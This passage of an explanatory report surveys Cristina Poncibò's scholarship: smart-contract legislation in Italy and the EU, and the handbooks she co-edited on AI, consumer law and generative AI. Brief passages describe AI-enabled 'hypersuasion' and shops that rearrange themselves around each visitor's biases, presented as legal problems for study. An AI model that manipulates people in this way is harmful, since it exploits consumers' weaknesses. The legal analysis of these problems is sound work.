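Italy was one of the countries that legislated early. A 2019 provision defines a smart contract as a program that runs on a distributed ledger (a type of shared record that includes blockchain) and automatically binds two or more parties when executed. The program counts as a written document if the parties have been identified through a process set by the government's digital agency. The agency had not yet issued the guidelines for that process when Poncibò finished her book in 2020.

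In *Dismantling Imaginaries about Smart Contracts* (2022), her report for an international congress of comparative lawyers, Poncibò criticises the Italian approach and asks whether smart contracts need new legislation at all. She first rejects three popular ideas about them: that technology will revive private rule-making, that perfect enforcement will free contracts from the state and its courts, and that contract law will turn into a kind of digital formalism, which she considers risky for weaker parties.

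The statute illustrates her concern about haste. Under its definition, execution binds the parties, although an agreement normally binds people before anyone carries it out. The passenger and the insurer have a contract as soon as they agree on the policy, before any plane is late. Legislators had also promised a legal benefit that depended on technical rules nobody had written.

### How the proposal has fared since 2020

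The EU has since chosen binding rules for much of the market. Its 2023 regulation on crypto-assets, MiCA, has applied in full since the end of 2024 and requires many issuers and trading platforms to obtain authorisation. MiCA is far more detailed than the light set of principles Poncibò wanted, but it replaces differing national rules with a single regime. It places duties on identifiable companies, much as earlier internet regulation did, and does not cover fully decentralised services that have no intermediary.

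The Data Act, another EU regulation of 2023, also supports her view. It sets requirements for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. *The Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists access controls, archiving of the code and transaction data, consistency with the underlying agreement, and a safe way to interrupt or end the program. The last requirement resembles the built-in remedies that she and DiMatteo had recommended, but it is a legal duty.

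These rules began to apply in September 2025. In November the European Commission proposed deleting them as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. That timing fits her complaint about hurried legislation. Frankfurt School's *Positions on individual provisions* (2026), a policy paper from a German business school, supports the deletion on the grounds that the provision is impracticable. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI, 2026) addressed the proposed deletion in a draft opinion in June. In July the national governments' compromise text on the Data Act was still open to negotiation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

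UNIDROIT and UNCITRAL, two of the partners in Turin's trade law master's, have come closest to what she had in mind. In 2023 UNIDROIT adopted principles on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies and tokens. The principles leave it to other law to decide whether a token is legally linked to an asset such as a flat, the dependence on state law that Poncibò had described. UNCITRAL followed in 2024 with a model law on automated contracting, under which a contract is not invalid merely because a computer system formed it or its terms are in code.

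Both texts are international and fairly general, and neither binds anyone until a state adopts it. But governments negotiated them, so they are not industry self-regulation. Poncibò was largely right that common principles were needed, but less right about who would write them. Given her worries about programmers, having governments negotiate the principles may be a better result than the one she proposed.

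## The books she edited with Larry DiMatteo, Michel Cannarsa and others

Poncibò has co-edited at least five books on law and technology since 2019, three of them with Larry DiMatteo. The four most recent have 87 numbered chapters in total, and she wrote or co-wrote four of those chapters. Editors of such books choose the subjects and recruit the contributors, who often disagree with one another, so most of the arguments in these volumes are not her own.

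### How the group works

DiMatteo teaches contract law at the University of Florida's business college and law school and is a former editor-in-chief of the *American Business Law Journal*. Michel Cannarsa is dean of law at Lyon Catholic University and has written a comparative study of liability for defective products. He had already contributed to a book on Chinese contract law that DiMatteo co-edited. Together with Poncibò, they cover American, French and Italian law.

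Geraint Howells, a consumer lawyer and executive dean at the University of Galway, gives the best account of how one of the books came about. In *AI and Consumers*, Howells (2024) recalls that DiMatteo and Poncibò offered to host a conference in Galway. The offer attracted him because he felt he knew too little about the technology, but he needed more persuading to become an editor. His main job was to read the chapters and write some introductory comments. DiMatteo and Poncibò therefore probably did most of the planning, though he does not say so.

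Twelve of the 19 chapters in the 2024 book have at least one author who had written a chapter of the 2022 handbook. These returning authors include Eliza Mik, who works in Hong Kong on automated transactions, and André Janssen, a private law scholar at Nijmegen. The overlap gives the books continuity, but readers hear repeatedly from a fairly small circle, mostly European specialists in contract and consumer law.

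### From smart contracts to AI

The first book, the 2019 Cambridge handbook on smart contracts, blockchain and digital platforms, examines whether ordinary contract law can handle agreements that software carries out. It generally concludes that smart contracts cannot replace contract law or the courts, although they may need some special regulation. Cannarsa wrote about how to interpret a contract, and the Dutch scholar Eric Tjong Tjin Tai wrote about excuses for not performing one, such as an event outside a party's control. Poncibò and DiMatteo's chapter on remedies is related to both subjects, because if a program cannot recognise an excuse, the parties have to sort out the consequences afterwards.

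DiMatteo, Poncibò and Cannarsa took on a much larger subject in their next book, *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They aim to make AI compatible with existing legal rules and democratic values. The 28 chapters are in seven parts, which cover the technology itself, contracts, liability, robots and vehicles, intellectual property, ethics and the future of AI. For example, Frank Pasquale writes about medical robots and Florence G'sell about AI judges.

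Some chapters are paired to examine the same question in two legal systems. Robert Heverly considers whether existing tort law, the law of compensation for harm, is ready for AI in the United States, and Jonas Knetsch does the same for continental Europe. The legal system matters even in a simple case, such as a delivery robot knocking over a pedestrian. Under French law, whoever controls an object can be liable for the harm it causes even if they weren't careless. In the United States, the pedestrian would usually have to show that the operator was careless or that the robot was defective.

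### The closing chapter of the 2022 handbook

Poncibò and Cannarsa (2022) close the handbook with *AI and the Law*, a ten-page chapter on how lawyers should study AI. They hope that legal rules can guide the technology's progress and limit abuse, but they call this hope tentative because AI seriously challenges legal theory and practice in all the main legal traditions.

Poncibò and Cannarsa's central idea is that AI is itself a "regulatory technology". They mean that AI can have the effect of a rule, and that some of these rules may conflict with public law. Companies usually use the phrase for software that helps them comply with the law.

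Suppose, for example, that a company's software ranks job applicants and has learned from past decisions to put people with long career breaks near the bottom. Managers interview only the top twenty. In practice, the company now has a rule against long career breaks, although no legislature or manager wrote it. Women take more breaks than men to care for children, so the rule may also violate equality law.

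The idea continues Poncibò's work on blockchain, where she treated technical design as one of the forces that govern a network. Programmers write a smart contract's rules, and an expert can find them in the code. The hiring program is a harder case because it derived its rule from data, and the company may not know the rule exists. In her blockchain book, Poncibò wanted the law to require openness about how developers design a network. That would not be enough for the hiring program, because someone would also have to test how it behaves.

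The interdisciplinary method is useful here. A computer scientist can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break and see how the ranking changes. A social scientist can estimate how many more women than men lose an interview as a result. A lawyer can then judge whether the company has a good enough reason for the difference. The computer scientist also needs the lawyer at the start, because a program can treat men and women equally by one measure and unequally by another, and only one of those measures may matter legally.

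Comparing legal systems can also reveal differences that a lawyer would miss by comparing only the statutes. EU and American law both restrict apparently neutral hiring practices that put one sex at a disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. But an American applicant who sues can usually demand internal documents and data from the company before trial, while courts in much of continental Europe order far less disclosure. The same hidden hiring rule could therefore be much easier to prove in Chicago than in Turin.

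Poncibò and Cannarsa conclude that these methods clearly show that AI is changing our understanding of the law. The hiring example supports a more modest conclusion, because existing equality law already applies to the company, whatever tool it uses, and the difficulty is mostly finding evidence. Calling AI a regulator can also draw attention away from the people who chose the software and benefit from it. If the term covered everything that influences behaviour, it would include prices and speed bumps. It is most useful when a program affects many people who cannot see or challenge its rule.

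### McGinnis on existential risk

In the chapter just before theirs, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the American law professor John McGinnis takes a very different view of regulation. He argues against current rules to prevent AI from destroying humanity because he thinks regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous and would hold back useful work. He considers the danger neither imminent nor probable, which he says makes it even harder to identify.

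He adds that rogue nations could gain a military advantage if well-functioning democracies were the only countries to restrict research. An international agreement would not solve this, because governments could not check for forbidden research in other countries. McGinnis would instead subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, and he expects this work to add to knowledge of the dangers.

An obvious weakness of his proposal is that if regulators cannot identify dangerous research, the officials who award subsidies will have trouble identifying safe research. He could reply that a mistaken subsidy does less damage than a mistaken ban, but this depends on the danger being remote. The chapter came out a few months before ChatGPT, and his judgment that the risk was neither imminent nor probable has aged worse than the rest of it. The point about verification is stronger, although very large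 data centres are easier to detect than a few researchers with a new idea.

McGinnis's chapter is evidence of the range of opinions the editors were willing to publish, not of Poncibò's own position. The two chapters do not directly contradict each other, because a government could reject special rules on human extinction and still regulate hiring software strictly.

### Contracts and consumers

In the same year Poncibò edited a narrower book with Martin Ebers, an IT lawyer at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and Mimi Zou, then at the University of Reading. *Contracting and Contract Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, Poncibò and Zou, 2022) follows a contract through its life in 14 chapters. The first part deals with how people form and consent to contracts, the second with software for drafting and managing them, and the third with what happens when something goes wrong.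 Ebers and colleagues say the book covers the EU, Italy, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and China.

The book is more technical than the Cambridge handbooks. Luca Cagliero of the Polytechnic University of Turin writes about software that summarises documents in several languages, and a team from Estonia and Finland discusses the copyright and data protection problems of building a chatbot. By contrast, John Linarelli approaches contract law through the philosophical idea of shared intentionality, people's ability to pursue an aim together. Poncibò's own chapter, "Remedies for Artificial Intelligence", returns to the subject she had worked on with DiMatteo.

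The 2024 handbook on AI and consumer law, which she edited with DiMatteo and Howells, is closest to her early work. In the preface, DiMatteo and colleagues ask whether existing consumer law can adapt to AI, and what new rules courts and legislatures should create where it cannot. They mention a suggestion to replace the reasonable consumer with a "vulnerable consumer" as the general standard, which resembles Incardona and Poncibò's 2007 proposal.

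The editors wrote the preface jointly, so it is better evidence of Poncibò's views than the other authors' chapters. In it, they favour regulating in advance to prevent the worst abuses. In her 2020 book on blockchain, she was much more worried about legislatures acting too soon. The difference may come from the subject, since individual consumers have less power to protect themselves than companies that trade on a blockchain.

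The book's five parts cover varied subjects. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and the philosopher Peter Singer assess AI's effect on consumers' well-being by three standards: objective goods such as freedom and health, the satisfaction of desires, and pleasure. Christian Twigg-Flesner examines "digital delegates", programs that buy things on a consumer's behalf, and whether the consumer should be able to step in before the program completes a purchase. Janssen and Tom Vennmanns consider whether AI could help judges decide claims under the EU's air passenger rules, which Poncibò had found hard to automate with a smart contract.

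Howells's opening chapter lists twelve uncertainties, from what AI is to how it will affect lawyers. He does not want society to give up hard-won consumer rights for the sake of new technology, but he accepts that the law will need some changes. Cambridge University Press's website shows all three editors' names above this chapter, but Howells wrote it alone. Poncibò's own chapter is on AI platforms.

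### Generative AI

Her most recent edited volume appears to be *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law* (2025), on systems that produce text, images and other material. She edited it with Zou, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and, again, Ebers. The book's 26 chapters begin with the technology and its effects on society, then compare how different countries regulate it. The third part covers individual areas of law, and the last covers AI in legal services, courts and public administration.

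Poncibò wrote the chapter on "hypersuasion", which she defines as "highly sophisticated and personalized forms of persuasion enabled by AI systems". The subject follows from her criticism of the average consumer standard. A fixed label can at least be tested on a sample of shoppers, but a chatbot can give each person a different argument.

Stefano Faraoni writes about a closely related problem. A shop can nudge customers towards healthy food by putting the salad in front of the sweets, but an AI system can rearrange an entire online shop around each visitor's biases. He argues in *Why Generative AI Is Not Cyrano de Bergerac* that EU law covers manipulation through deception but misses some other forms, especially those involving large generative models, and that the EU should redraft its legislation.

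Ugo Pagallo's chapter returns to existential risk. He accepts that some of the risks are real but sometimes finds the people who warn of them unconvincing. His example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has warned of human extinction while his company carries on as usual.

Poncibò may also have edited the book on European insurance law that she presented with Piotr Tereszkiewicz, but IUSE's announcement of the talk doesn't name the book's editors.

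### Reviews

Reviewing the 2022 handbook in the journal *Prometheus* (2023), Tania Sourdin called it "an outstanding book that provides much food for thought". The quotation comes from the publisher's publicity, which selects praise. Two other endorsements on the same list carry less weight as independent opinions because Roger Brownsword wrote the handbook's foreword and Pagallo is a colleague of Poncibò's at Turin.

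Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, reviewed the 2025 handbook more fully. In *Book Review*, Bell (2025) welcomes its international authorship and practical spirit, and likes that it explores questions more than it lays down answers. He recommends it to experts and to readers who know nothing about generative AI. The review appeared in the law journal of the University of New South Wales, where Zou now works, and largely repeats the speech Bell gave when he launched the book.

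Bell's only real reservation was that some of the regulations in the book had changed since publication. In his *Remarks on the launch* (2025), he predicted that there would be no second edition because the field moves too fast.

Parts of the earlier volumes are also out of date. In the 2022 handbook, Ebers analyses the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, which changed considerably before the EU adopted it. Cannarsa's chapter in the 2024 book discusses a proposed directive on AI liability that the Commission abandoned the following year. The chapters on general questions, such as Heverly's and Knetsch's on tort law, should stay useful for longer.
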